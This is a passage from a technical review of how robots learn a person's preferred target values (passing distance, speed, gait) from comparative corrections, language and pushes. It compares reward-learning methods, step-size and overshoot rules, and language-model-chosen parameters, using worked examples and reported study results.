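In 100 simulated trials of 15 corrections each, the runs improved but fell short of the best available. Yang and colleagues explain that each step ignores the earlier ones, so the robot can get stuck looping between good runs that are not the best.

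The formula makes such loops especially likely for a person with a target. ψ · ϕ₀ is the same for every candidate. If all the trajectory vectors have the same length, the denominator is also constant, so the robot picks the run with the largest ψ · ϕ′, whatever run it started from. "Farther" always leads to the same distant pass and "closer" to the same near one. Someone who wants 1.2 m could alternate between the two words indefinitely, even if the set contains a pass at exactly 1.2 m.

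Reward learning avoids this problem because the network trains on the whole history of corrections. It can fit a curve that rises at one distance and falls at another, if the comparisons are true.

### Tests without target-valued users

None of the simulations tested whether the network finds such a curve. Every simulated user in both papers had a linear reward, with random weights on the hand-made features, so none wanted a moderate speed or a middle distance for its own sake. The simulated user compared the current run with the best one and tended to comment on the feature with the largest weighted difference. A user with a positive weight on distance would therefore often say "farther" and seldom "closer".

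Within those limits, the method's reward model improved faster than one trained on choices between two runs, and it improved faster still when the system chose informative runs to show.

In the studies with people, a real robot arm had to take a spoon from a hook above a stove while avoiding a pan. Ten participants first corrected single runs without reward learning, for up to ten rounds. They rated the experience positively, but they fell into two clusters, with some satisfied after a few rounds and others needing many more. The robot had only 32 runs to choose from, and the researchers suspect that some participants wanted one that wasn't among them.

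The same ten people then taught the robot a reward with 20 phrases and, separately, with 20 choices between two runs. They scored the language method 23.9% higher on average, and each phrase took 11.3% less time than a choice, even though they had to type it. Nine of the ten called the language method time-efficient and only one said the same of the paired choices, but eight found the paired choices convenient, compared with six for language. They also rated the robot's best run significantly higher with language over the whole session.

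Hirota and colleagues recruited ten more people to compare chosen runs with random ones. Scores were 8.3% higher on average with chosen runs, but the advantage in ratings of the learned behaviour was not significant. With 32 runs and 20 questions, random selection already covered much of the set.

These studies are good evidence that people can teach a robot with comparative phrases, but weak evidence about teaching it target values. Everyone had instructions to get the spoon and avoid the pan. The first ten people could also adjust the speed to their liking, and the second ten could ask for other changes they preferred, such as a different distance from the pan. But the published results cover ratings and response times, so they don't show whether anyone wanted a middle speed or distance and got it.

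### A linear reward on a sphere

To choose which run to show next, Hirota and colleagues needed to predict what a person would say about any run. For this step they assumed that the reward is linear in the learned vector, r = w · ϕ, and that both w and ϕ have a length of about 1. The second assumption changes what a linear reward can represent. Multiplying out the squared distance between the two vectors gives

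‖ϕ − w‖² = ‖ϕ‖² + ‖w‖² − 2w · ϕ = 2 − 2w · ϕ

A higher reward therefore always means a smaller distance from w. The weight vector is also the position of the best run, and the linear reward behaves like an ideal point model.

In the mug example, the encoder could map distances evenly onto a semicircle, from 0.3 m at 0° to 3.0 m at 180°. The target of 1.2 m would then be at 60°, so w = (0.50, 0.87).

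| Closest distance | Angle | ϕ | Reward, w · ϕ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0° | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| 0.6 m | 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.77 |
| 1.2 m | 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | 1 |
| 2.4 m | 140° | (−0.77, 0.64) | 0.17 |
| 3.0 m | 180° | (−1, 0) | −0.50 |

The first coordinate falls steadily with distance, and the second is highest in the middle of the range. The second coordinate therefore plays the same role as the squared distance in a reward with d and d².

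The predictions about phrases are also correct. Hirota and colleagues make the probability of a phrase proportional to ψ · (w − ϕ), which measures how well the phrase's direction matches the direction from the current run to the best one. Let "farther" be (−1, 0) and "closer" be (1, 0). At 0.6 m, w − ϕ is (−0.44, 0.52), so "farther" fits. At 2.4 m, it is (1.27, 0.22), so "closer" fits. One set of weights explains both corrections, which no weight on raw distance could do.

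But this works only if the encoder puts the runs on a sphere, and the training doesn't guarantee that because it only discourages vectors longer than 1. The encoder could instead place the distances along a straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The alignment loss would be the same, because it depends only on movement in the direction of the phrase. Only the two ends of that line have length 1, and a linear reward is again highest at one end.

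The sphere doesn't fix the explicit loss either. With a linear reward, the imagined run's advantage over the real one is w · (ϕ + ψ) − w · ϕ = w · ψ, which doesn't depend on where the robot was. For the target of 1.2 m, w · ψ is −0.50 for "farther", so the loss treats a correct "farther" at 0.6 m as a mistake. Equal numbers of "farther" and "closer" would push the first coordinate of w to zero. At best, that puts the target at 90°, or 1.65 m, regardless of where the robot was when the person corrected it.

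Hirota and colleagues avoid this problem by using the linear model only to choose runs, then training a neural network on the answers. Any ability to learn a target value therefore comes from the network, or from an encoder that happens to transform the feature nonlinearly. They acknowledge that a person's real reward may have several peaks or may not be a linear function of interpretable features.

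### Gaussian process rewards

Researchers were fitting free-form rewards to comparisons well before they used language for it. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. An engineer chooses a kernel, a function that determines how strongly the rewards at two feature values are correlated. A common one is

k(d, d′) = exp(−(d − d′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the curve can bend. If ℓ is 0.5 m, the rewards at 1.0 m and 1.1 m have a correlation of 0.98, and those at 1.0 m and 2.5 m have a correlation of 0.01. Each comparison shifts the distribution towards curves consistent with it. The robot then has a best estimate of the reward at every distance and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

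*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a form of mini-golf. A robot arm hit a ball towards eight targets, and the only features were the speed and angle of the shot. Ten people gave each target a score from 2 to 9, and the robot didn't know the scores. A linear reward on speed and angle is always highest for a shot near a corner of the reachable area, so it can't favour a moderate speed.

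The robot asked each person 15 questions per method, each a choice between two shots. The table shows how often the learned reward predicted the person's answers to five new questions, and how people rated the final shot on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
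| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. The linear reward occasionally did well when a person's favourite target was near the edge. The participants set the scores themselves and many of the targets required moderate shots, so this is more direct evidence about middle values than the spoon study. However, the participants compared pairs of shots rather than saying "harder" or "softer".

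In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that a robot could keep a belief about whether the reward is linear and use that belief to choose its questions, but they did not implement this.

### Longer and shorter steps

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) combined a Gaussian process with directional corrections. Its algorithm, CoSpar, adjusts the gait of Atalante, a motorized exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. After each walk, the wearer said whether it was better or worse than the one before. The wearer could also ask for a longer or shorter step, which meant a change of 20% of the range, or a slightly longer or shorter one, which meant 10%. Step lengths ranged from 8 to 18 cm, so these changes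 were 2 cm and 1 cm.

CoSpar stores such a request as a comparison that ranks the suggested gait above the one the wearer just tried. If someone asks for a longer step at 10 cm, the algorithm records that 12 cm is better than 10 cm, but nothing about 18 cm. To choose the next walk, it draws one preference curve at random from its current posterior distribution and tries the step length that is best on that curve. The trials spread out early on, when the curves differ widely, and concentrate around the wearer's favourite step length as the distribution narrows.

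Three able-bodied people each completed 20 walks, with 15 step lengths to choose from. After five walks the algorithm had narrowed down each person's preferred region. At the end, each person walked with the step lengths that had the highest, middle and lowest estimated comfort, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them as the model predicted. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six, so three correct rankings are unlikely to be luck. However, telling the best step length from the worst is a fairly easy test.

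One of the three repeated the procedure with two parameters at a time, first step length and step duration, then step length and step width. The blind rankings again agreed with the model. In simulations on 100 random two-parameter landscapes, adding suggestions to the comparisons improved the results in all three versions of the algorithm.

CoSpar was harder to scale up because it updates its belief about every combination of parameter values, and six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) solved this with a version called LineCoSpar. In each round, LineCoSpar draws a random line through the best gait so far and considers only the points on that line and the gaits already in its data.

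Six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits that varied in six parameters. In an unannounced test, each person then compared their predicted best gait with four random ones. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. In total, they preferred it in 20 of 24 comparisons, against 12 expected by chance. Comparison with random gaits is a weak test, and the method seems to have failed for the person who preferred the predicted gait only once.

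The learned optima look much more like targets than like monotone preferences. The predicted best step lengths were 8.4, 12.7, 13.6, 13.7, 16.1 and 17.7 cm. Two of these are close to an end of the range, but the other four are well inside it, which a linear reward on step length alone could not produce. The best step durations were between 0.92 and 1.11 seconds, in a range from 0.85 to 1.15. These estimates are uncertain after only 30 walks. Still, the wearers were judging their own comfort, whereas participants in many of the robot-arm studies taught a behaviour that the researchers had chosen.

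### The price of flexibility

A model that can take any shape needs more data to determine which shape is right. Five correct answers are enough to narrow the mug's range to 10 cm if the curve is known to have a single peak. Without that knowledge, the curve may rise or fall at any of the 26 boundaries between 10 cm intervals. With a smooth kernel, a correction at one distance also provides information about nearby distances, which reduces the need for extra data but doesn't eliminate it.

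Neural networks can need far more data. In Katz, Maleki and colleagues' *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), 15 people each answered 100 questions comparing pairs of simulated drives. The researchers used each person's answers to train one feature, which they added to four hand-made ones. For one driver, the new feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road. This shows that a network can learn a preferred middle value from comparisons, although one of the hand-made features already peaked at the same heading, so the network did not have to learn the preference from the comparisons alone.

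The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose answers the hand-made features already predicted best. Katz and colleagues warn that learning all the features this way might take too much data. Few people would make 100 corrections to a robot holding a mug. When volunteers taught weights to Jin and colleagues' simulated robots, they needed only three or four corrections per successful round.

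The other drawback appears outside the range of values that the person has seen. Suppose the mug robot uses a Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.5 m and a mean of zero before any corrections. It stores "farther" at 0.6 m as a preference for 0.9 m, and "closer" at 2.4 m as a preference for 2.1 m. The table shows the most probable reward curve, scaled so that its highest value is 1.

| Closest distance | Estimated reward |
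|---|---|
| 0.3 m | −0.60 |
| 0.6 m | −0.27 |
| 0.9 m | 0.36 |
| 1.2 m | 0.85 |
| 1.5 m | 1 |
| 2.4 m | −0.27 |
| 2.7 m | −0.60 |
| 3.0 m | −0.50 |
| 6.0 m | 0 |

The curve is sensible between the two corrections. It peaks at 1.5 m, halfway between them, and further corrections would move the peak towards 1.2 m. Beyond 2.7 m the curve rises again, because the comparisons lose their influence and the estimate returns to its starting value of zero. In a large hall, the model would rate a pass at 6 m above one at 2.4 m, although the person has said that 2.4 m is too far. A robot that has learned bounds, or a bowl around a target, would not make this mistake.

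The estimate after the first correction also depends on the engineer's settings. When the only correction is "farther" at 0.6 m, the estimated reward peaks at about 1.26 m with a length scale of 0.5 m and at about 1.75 m with a length scale of 1 m.

Engineers can limit the damage by keeping the robot within the range of distances that the person has seen. They can also start the Gaussian process from a gentle upside-down bowl instead of a flat line, so that the estimate falls where there is no data. But then they have again assumed that the feature has a target, which the flexible model was supposed to learn. Someone also still has to choose the features for a flexible model. Bıyık and colleagues note that their method becomes slow with many features, and that using whole trajectories as input is usually unrealistic.

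### Corrections as preferences over time

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) gets more data by extracting more than one comparison from each correction. It uses what the robot was doing before the person stepped in as well as what the person did next. The study used 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a real seven-jointed arm as it picked up and placed objects.

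Wang pairs the corrected movement with the robot's planned movement at 30 points after the person steps in, and treats the corrected one as better at each point. For the period before the person steps in, one version assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse. Another assumes that it improved to a peak and then got worse, and estimates the time of the peak along with the reward.

The peak version fits cases where a robot drifts past a target. Suppose the robot with the mug moves outwards from 0.6 m and the person, who wants 1.2 m, stops it at 1.8 m. With a steady decline, the robot ranks 0.6 m above 1.2 m, but with a peak it can rank 1.2 m above both ends of the movement.

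Wang tested whether the learned values could identify where the person wanted the object to go. The table gives the mismatch between the inferred and true locations (0 is a perfect match).

| Source of the comparisons | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected movement beats planned movement at each point | 1.57 | 0.07 |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 2.10 | 0.16 |
| Peak and then decline | 2.57 | 0.24 |

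The neural network was far better with every kind of comparison. The results also support treating a correction as a local comparison. When the network compared each moment only with the next, the mismatch was 0.16 for steady decline and 0.24 for the peak version. When it compared moments any distance apart, the mismatch rose to 0.22 and 0.50.

The peak version did worse than steady decline here, and also predicted the time of the next intervention less accurately. This is only weak evidence against using it to learn targets, because none of the features was a comfort distance or a preferred speed. They described things like the distance to the goal and how closely the arm followed an expected path. When an arm has to put an object in a particular place, moving away from the goal is normally worse.

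Wang trained each model on about 500 corrections, many more than a single owner would give. But in most comparisons the networks did about as well on people absent from the training data, so a manufacturer could pool corrections from many customers. The pooled data could teach a network that liking usually rises and then falls as distance increases, and each customer's own corrections would then only have to locate the peak. The study used the learned values only for prediction, and did not test whether a robot acting on them would need fewer corrections.

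## How far to move after a correction, and overshooting

A robot that hears "farther" at 0.6 m has to choose a distance for its next pass. The word gives only the direction, so the size of the change has to come from a fixed rule, the person's hand, the range of preferences the robot still considers possible, or a language model's guess. If the change is too small, the person has to repeat the correction, and if it is too large, the robot overshoots the target.

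### Fixed and shrinking steps

The simplest rule is to move by the same amount after every correction. Suppose the person with the mug wants 1.2 m and the robot always moves by 0.8 m. If the person says "farther" at 0.6 m, the robot moves to 1.4 m. The person then says "closer", and it moves back to 0.6 m. It alternates between these two distances for as long as the person keeps correcting it.

Halving the step whenever the correction changes direction solves this. The first step of 0.8 m again takes the robot to 1.4 m. The person then says "closer", so the robot halves the step to 0.4 m and passes at 1.0 m. When the person says "farther", the robot halves the step again to 0.2 m and passes at 1.2 m.

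If this person accepts any distance within 10 cm of the target, a fixed step of up to 20 cm can't jump over the acceptable range. The table shows how many corrections each rule needs.

| Step | Starting at 0.6 m | Starting at 3.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 m | 5 | 17 |
| Always 0.2 m | 3 | 9 |
| Always 0.8 m | never arrives | never arrives |
| 0.8 m, halved at each reversal | 3 | 6 |

Small fixed steps are safe but tedious when the robot starts far from the target. The shrinking step is faster from 3.0 m, but one step moves the robot from 1.4 m to 0.6 m, so the mug passes at half the distance the person wants.

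The shrinking step resembles interval halving, except that the robot stores only its last direction and step size. If the target were 0.8 m, the robot would go from 0.6 m to 1.4 m, then to 1.0 m, and then back to 0.6 m, which the person has already rejected. But storing so little helps after a mistake. Suppose the person wants 1.2 m and accidentally says "farther" at 1.4 m. The robot moves to 2.2 m and then, after correct answers, to 1.8, 1.4, 1.0 and finally 1.2 m. With strict interval halving, the mistake would have ruled out every distance below 1.4 m, including the target.

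### When a gradient step overshoots

A robot could instead take larger steps when the person minds more. Suppose the person's reward for a distance d is

R = −k(d − T)²

where T is the target and k sets how sharply the reward curves. The slope of this curve is −2k(d − T), which is steep far from the target and zero at the target itself. A gradient step moves the robot by the slope times a step size η:

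new d = d − 2ηk(d − T)

Subtracting T from both sides gives

new d − T = (1 − 2ηk)(d − T)

Each step therefore multiplies the robot's error by 1 − 2ηk. If 2ηk is less than 1, the robot approaches the target from one side. If 2ηk is greater than 1, the factor is negative and the robot overshoots every time. The errors still shrink as long as ηk is less than 1. At ηk = 1 the robot keeps alternating between two distances, and above 1 each error is larger than the one before. The table shows the first three moves from 0.6 m when the target is 1.2 m.

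| ηk | Error multiplied by | Next three distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.90, 1.05, 1.13 m |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.20, 1.20, 1.20 m |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.50, 1.05, 1.28 m |
| 1 | −1 | 1.80, 0.60, 1.80 m |
| 1.1 | −1.2 | 1.92, 0.34, 2.24 m |

The engineer chooses η, but k depends on the person. With η = 0.5, a robot reaches the target in one step if the person's k is 1. If the person cares twice as much about distance from the target, the robot swings back and forth across it forever, and if they care three times as much, its errors grow. The people who care most therefore get the worst behaviour, unless the robot also learns k.

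A spoken "farther" reveals only the sign of the slope. A robot that knows the sign but not the steepness can only take steps of a fixed size. A push might convey more, if people push harder when the robot is farther from the target.

Even a robot that knew the slope exactly could miss the target, because real discomfort doesn't always flatten out near the target. For personal space, Welsch and colleagues measured a rise in discomfort of 1.35 points per centimetre on the near side and 0.46 on the far side. At those rates, gradient steps would be about three times as long outwards as inwards, and they wouldn't shrink as the robot got closer to the target. With steps of 0.6 m out and 0.2 m in, a robot that starts at 1.1 m goes to 1.7, 1.5 and 1.3 m and then returns to 1.1 m.

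### Using the direction and ignoring the size

Jin and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to get the direction of a correction right than its size. If the person with the mug minds too near and too far equally, an outward push from 0.6 m helps as long as it ends short of 1.8 m, but a push from 1.1 m must end short of 1.3 m. As the robot improves, the range of helpful pushes shrinks from 1.2 m to 20 cm, even though "farther" is correct at both distances.

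The same holds for a robot with many joints or rotors. Half of all possible corrections point in a helpful direction, however close the robot is to the desired motion. With r weights, each correction is sure to eliminate a smaller share, 1/r, of the possible weight combinations.

After each correction, the robot finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region of weights that are still possible, and acts on the weights at the ellipsoid's centre. The changes in the weights therefore tend to be large at first and shrink as the region does. If there is only one unknown, the region is an interval and the robot uses its midpoint.

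Jin and colleagues also derive the largest number of corrections the method can need:

K = r ln(R/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

R is the largest size a weight can have at the start, and ε is the desired accuracy. K is 55 for a simulated pendulum with four weights, R = 5 and ε = 0.1. This is a worst case for learning the weights, but the robot's motion usually becomes right much sooner.

The researchers used the pendulum to compare their method with the additive update, which depends on the size of each correction. A computer generated the corrections from known true weights. Every correction pointed in the right direction and came at a random moment, and all corrections within a run had the same size.

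| Size of each correction | Result with the additive update |
|---|---|
| 0.00125 | Fast progress, then a sharp rise in error after about 30 corrections |
| 0.001 | No such rise |
| 0.0008 | Stable but slow |

Jin and colleagues suggest that the largest corrections became over-corrections once the pendulum was close to the desired motion. The largest correction size was only 56% greater than the smallest, so the additive update had only a narrow range of sizes between slow learning and instability. With the two larger sizes, it also settled on the wrong weights, although the middle size still produced the right motion. The directional method found the true weights in all three runs and needed fewer corrections.

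This comparison puts the additive update at a disadvantage because the simulated person pushed as strongly near the goal as far from it, while a real person would probably ease off. The three runs also used different random timings, which could account for some of the differences.

The study with 17 volunteers partly answers the first objection, since they controlled the size of each correction by how long they held down a key. They succeeded in 80% of rounds with the arm and 82% with the quadrotor using the additive update, compared with 98% and 94% using the directional method, which ignores the size. With the additive update, they also lost an average of 0.82 rounds with the arm and 0.24 with the quadrotor before they began to succeed consistently, compared with none with the directional method.

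Holding a key is a less natural way to indicate the size of a correction than pushing an arm by hand, so the gap might be smaller with physical pushes. The games also left more room for error than a preferred distance of 1.2 m does, because any motion that reached the goal counted as a success if it avoided the obstacle or went through the gate.

### Letting the person supply the size

A robot can also leave the size to the person while the motion is under way. In *No, to the Right* (2023), Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues describe LILAC, a system in which words select a direction of movement and a joystick controls the amount. If the user says "tilt down a little bit" while the arm is putting a book on a shelf, LILAC changes what the joystick does, so that moving it now tilts the gripper. The arm's action is

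a = Bz

where z is the position of the joystick on its two axes and B is a matrix that LILAC computes from the user's words and, where needed, the state of the scene. The columns of B are directions in which the arm can move and turn, and z determines how far it goes in each. The system never has to work out how much "a little bit" is, because the user stops when the tilt looks right.

Twelve people using a real arm completed more tasks with LILAC than with a version that accepted only one instruction per task, and more than a fully autonomous robot did. LILAC works well for people who already steer the arm, as many users of assistive arms do. It suits the mug robot less well, because the person would need a joystick for every pass. LILAC also doesn't store the final amount as a preference, so the user has to supply it again next time.

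Some people can say how large a correction they want. *NARRATE* (2024), by Ismail, Arbues and colleagues, uses GPT-4 to turn instructions into mathematical formulas for a robot arm's planner. In one example, the user asks the arm to double the speed of its gripper, and the language model puts a factor of two into the formula. Phrases like "double" and "half a metre farther" specify the size of the change almost completely. But someone who says only "farther" may not know how much farther they want until they see the robot's next pass.

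### Capping the effect of words

QuickLAP uses the push to limit how much the words can change a weight. Abi Nader and colleagues cap the language model's proposed shift, μ, at five times the change in the feature, ΔΦ:

capped μ = sign(μ) × min(|μ|, 5|ΔΦ|)

QuickLAP caps the shift that the language model proposes for a feature's weight at five times ΔΦ, the change the push makes to that feature. If a push raises a feature by 0.2 and the model proposes a shift of 6, the largest its instructions allow, QuickLAP uses 1.0. For a feature that the words concern, the final weight change is close to a weighted average of ΔΦ and the capped shift, so speech can make the change at most about five times as large as it would have been from the push alone. If the push doesn't change a feature, the cap is zero and the words have no effect on that feature's weight.

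Abi Nader and colleagues added the cap to prevent instability. It also limits the damage from a bad guess, which matters because QuickLAP relies on the proposed shifts being right on average. They describe calibrating language models to meet this assumption as an open problem.

However, the cap limits the change in the weight, not the change in the robot's behavior. With a reward on raw distance alone, any positive weight still sends the mug to 3.0 m. With the earlier detour penalty, the best distance is 0.6 + w/2, so a weight change of five times the push moves the robot by 2.5 times the push. If someone nudges the arm from 1.1 m to 1.2 m, the next pass could then be at 1.35 m. With half the detour penalty, it could be at 1.6 m.

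A limit on the behaviour itself would be easier to understand. For example, an engineer could decide that one correction must not change the closest distance by more than 50 cm, however much the weights change.

### Language models that choose the new value

A language model can also choose the target directly. *Language to Rewards* (2023) was an early step toward this. According to Ismail and colleagues, its language model selects functions and parameters from a predefined library, and a planner computes the motion with the highest reward.

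In NARRATE, the language model writes its own formulas, including numerical limits. When an arm had to move above one cube without hitting the others, the model set a required clearance of half a cube's width. In simulation, such limits raised the success rate for stacking four cubes from 50% to 92% and cut failures from collisions from 48% to 2%. Unlike the clearance needed around the cubes, which depends on their geometry, how close a person wants a mug to pass can't be determined from the scene.

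*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) applies the idea to speed, which people do have preferences about. The planner for its simulated car penalizes any deviation from a reference speed. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, can change both the reference speed and six weights. A request to go slower can therefore lower the target itself, whereas QuickLAP's target speed is fixed.

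The prompt contains the current settings, a description of the traffic and the passenger's request. The language model has to answer in four steps:

- Restate what the passenger wants and how the settings should reflect it.
- List all the weights as whole numbers from 0 to 10.
- Give the reference speed.
- Explain the changes in simple terms, without technical details.

The software divides each weight by the average of the six and multiplies it by a value that experts tuned for smooth, safe driving. An answer can raise a weight to at most six times its tuned value, by giving that weight a 10 and the other five zeros. The prompt limits the reference speed only to the car's maximum speed.

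The prompt also includes example rules, all about weights. One raises the weight on speed tracking and lowers the penalty on acceleration when the car needs to speed up hard. Another lowers the weight on speed tracking when the car should go slowly and be ready to brake. No rule covers how far to move the reference speed, so the language model has to translate "late" or "conservative" into metres per second on its own.

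The researchers tested eight requests while the car merged into a lane of traffic. The table shows four of them, and the fourth directly followed the third.

| Request | Reference speed | Average speed driven |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 10 m/s | 3.33 m/s |
| "Be conservative." | 10 m/s | 3.14 m/s |
| "I am running late." | 15 m/s | 3.53 m/s |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 20 m/s | 3.52 m/s |

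The changes go in sensible directions, but their sizes look rough. In all the experiments, the language model output only 10, 12, 15 or 20 m/s. It output 10 m/s both when the passenger was dizzy and when the passenger felt better and asked the car to drive normally, so only the weights differed between the two cases.

The simulation doesn't show whether any of these speeds was right, because the surrounding traffic held the car to about 3.5 m/s. Raising the reference from 15 to 20 m/s left the average speed almost unchanged. The car steered more abruptly, averaging 0.85 radians per second instead of 0.70, because the language model had also lowered the penalties on steering.

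Before the car applies any change, the passenger reads the plain description and either confirms it or asks for something different. This is a useful check on the direction of the change, but a weak one on its size. In one experiment, a passenger asked the car to be "super fast" and then added, "Keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic." When the car had already applied the first request, the reference speed stayed at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. When the passenger added the same words at the confirmation stage, the speed became 12 m/s, or 43 km/h, and the description called the target speed "slightly increased". A passenger who approved that description would not have known the new speed. Adding it to the description in kilometres per hour would fix this.

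Martinez-Baselga and colleagues wrote all the requests and replies themselves. Their results show that a language model can move a target when asked, but not that passengers would like the new value.

### How accurately language models change things by a requested amount

The size of a change is easier to measure in text, because software can compute the reading level before and after. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, novels and plot summaries. The requests concerned reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The researchers put each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 that covered the middle 95% of their texts.

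They also gave words for amounts a fixed meaning. A prompt said "slightly" for a change of less than 0.2 and "much" for one of more than 0.5, with no modifier in between. They then scored each rewrite on two kinds of error:

- Miscalibration is how far the rewrite overshot or undershot in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. A perfect rewrite scores 0, and an unchanged text scores 1.
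- Side effects are the share of the change that went in directions nobody asked for, from 0 to 1.

In the main test, each of 2,048 prompts asked for changes to up to three attributes at once. The median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A robot with an error of 0.455 on a 60 cm move would miss by about 27 cm.

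Larger and newer models did much less to reduce the side effects. The best median of any model was 0.718. When Chang and colleagues asked for harder text without mentioning formality, the rewrites also tended to become more formal. Requests that went against this tendency, such as those for harder but less formal text, had larger overall errors.

As the researchers acknowledge, some of the miscalibration is unavoidable because nobody told the models what "slightly" and "much" meant on the scale. To reduce this problem, they counted a rewrite as accurate if it fell within the same broad range as the request. More detailed instructions that omitted the order to leave everything else alone cut the smaller model's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

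A simpler experiment covered only reading difficulty and formality, and most prompts asked for a change in just one of them. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for producing text close to the requested values. The table gives the average errors.

| Version of the model | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.986 | 0.147 |
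| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Before training, the model's miscalibration was about the same as if it had returned every text unchanged. It did return the text unchanged for 13% of the prompts, which also kept its side effects low. After training, it no longer copied texts, and its changes were much closer to the requested size. Training that rewarded only the right size of change and ignored side effects gave worse results on both miscalibration and side effects.

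The experiment shows that a language model can learn to make changes of a given size if software measures the result. A robot has an advantage because its planner can compute a path's closest distance before the robot moves. If the language model specifies 1.4 m and the planned path passes at 1.6 m, the robot can correct the path immediately.

But this only ensures that the robot moves by the amount it chose, not that it chose the right amount. Chang and colleagues knew the requested value for every prompt because they had set it themselves, whereas a person who says "a bit farther" doesn't state their target. A manufacturer could train a robot on what most customers mean by "a bit" to get a reasonable first step. But someone who wants 1.2 m might still say "a bit farther" at both 0.9 m and 1.1 m.

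### When to risk overshooting

An overshoot is useful because it bounds the target from the other side. If the robot moves outwards from 0.6 m in steps of 20 cm and the person says "farther" at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m, the robot learns only that the target is above 1.0 m. If the robot instead jumps to 1.4 m after the first "farther" and the person then says "closer", two corrections place the target between 0.6 m and 1.4 m.

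A robot that never overshoots also tends to stop too early. Suppose a person prefers a distance of 1.2 m and tolerates errors of 10 cm. If the robot moves out in steps of 10 cm, the person stops correcting it at 1.1 m, the near edge of the acceptable range, and the robot has no reason to try 1.2 m.

The discomfort an overshoot causes depends on its direction. At the rates Welsch and colleagues measured, being 20 cm too close adds about 27 points of discomfort, while being 20 cm too far away adds about 9. A robot should therefore take a larger step after "farther" than after "closer".

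The same rates suggest where to pass when the target could be anywhere between 0.6 m and 1.4 m. Expected discomfort is lowest where the probability that the target is nearer than the robot equals

1.35 / (1.35 + 0.46) = 0.75

That point is three quarters of the way out, at about 1.2 m, while the midpoint is 1.0 m. The average discomfort is about 14 points there and 18 at the midpoint. Learning is slower, because one correction leaves an average of 62% of the interval instead of 50%. The lower discomfort is probably worth the slower learning for a robot that carries hot coffee past someone every day. The rates describe distance from a stranger, not from a robot, so an engineer should treat the exact fraction as a starting point.

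Speed has a similar asymmetry, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s. Suppose a passenger says "faster" at 10 m/s and would be happiest at 12. A jump to 20 m/s would quickly establish an upper limit on the passenger's preferred speed, but it would also quadruple the stopping distance until the next correction. It is safer to raise the speed in small steps and lower it in larger ones.

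Limiting the target does not by itself make a trial safe. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested their car on a ramp where another vehicle did not give way. They derived one set of weights from a description that put safety first, and another from a description of a car that had already merged and had a clear road ahead. The reference speed was 10 m/s in both cases. The second set gave more weight to speed and less to risk. With it, the car crashed during the merge, even though the planner also had a very large penalty for paths with a high probability of collision, which the language model could not change.

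Where possible, the robot can test its largest changes before it moves. It could draw the planned path on a screen, or project it onto the floor, and let the person say "closer" or "farther". An overshoot would then waste only a few seconds. People may judge a line on the floor differently from a hot mug moving past them, so the robot would still need small corrections during the first real passes.

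## Telling a target from a trade-off or a threshold

Several explanations fit a person saying "farther" when the mug passes at 0.6 m and "closer" when it passes at 2.4 m. The most obvious is a target distance somewhere in between, but the others lead to different behaviour when the situation changes.

### Why people reverse direction

The person may like 1.2 m best, as in the running example. Or they may want as much distance as possible but also want their coffee soon, so that beyond 1.2 m the longer wait outweighs the extra comfort. Someone who stops caring about extra distance at 1.2 m could also say "closer" at 2.4 m because of the wait. The reversal could also be a slip in one of the two corrections, or a change of mind after the person got used to the robot between runs.

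A robot that mistakes a trade-off for a target stays at 1.2 m even when a wider pass would have no downside, so someone frightened of hot coffee gets less room than they could have had. The opposite mistake, treating a target as a trade-off, leads to the error calculated earlier, where the robot passes at 2.6 m in a room where the direct path was already too far away.

### Changing the cost of a detour

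One test is to change how much the person minds the detour and see whether the reversal point moves. Suppose the direct path passes at 0.6 m and the wait for a wider pass costs the person c(d − 0.6)². On a working morning c is 1, and on a relaxed Sunday it is 0.5. Three people could all have a reversal point of 1.2 m on the working morning:

- With a target, the person's liking is −(d − 1.2)², and they don't mind the wait.
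- With a trade-off, it is 1.2d − c(d − 0.6)², which peaks at 0.6 + 0.6/c.
- With a threshold, it rises by 2.4 per metre up to 1.2 m and then stays flat, minus the same cost of waiting.

The last column of the table is for another room, where the direct path itself passes at 2.4 m.

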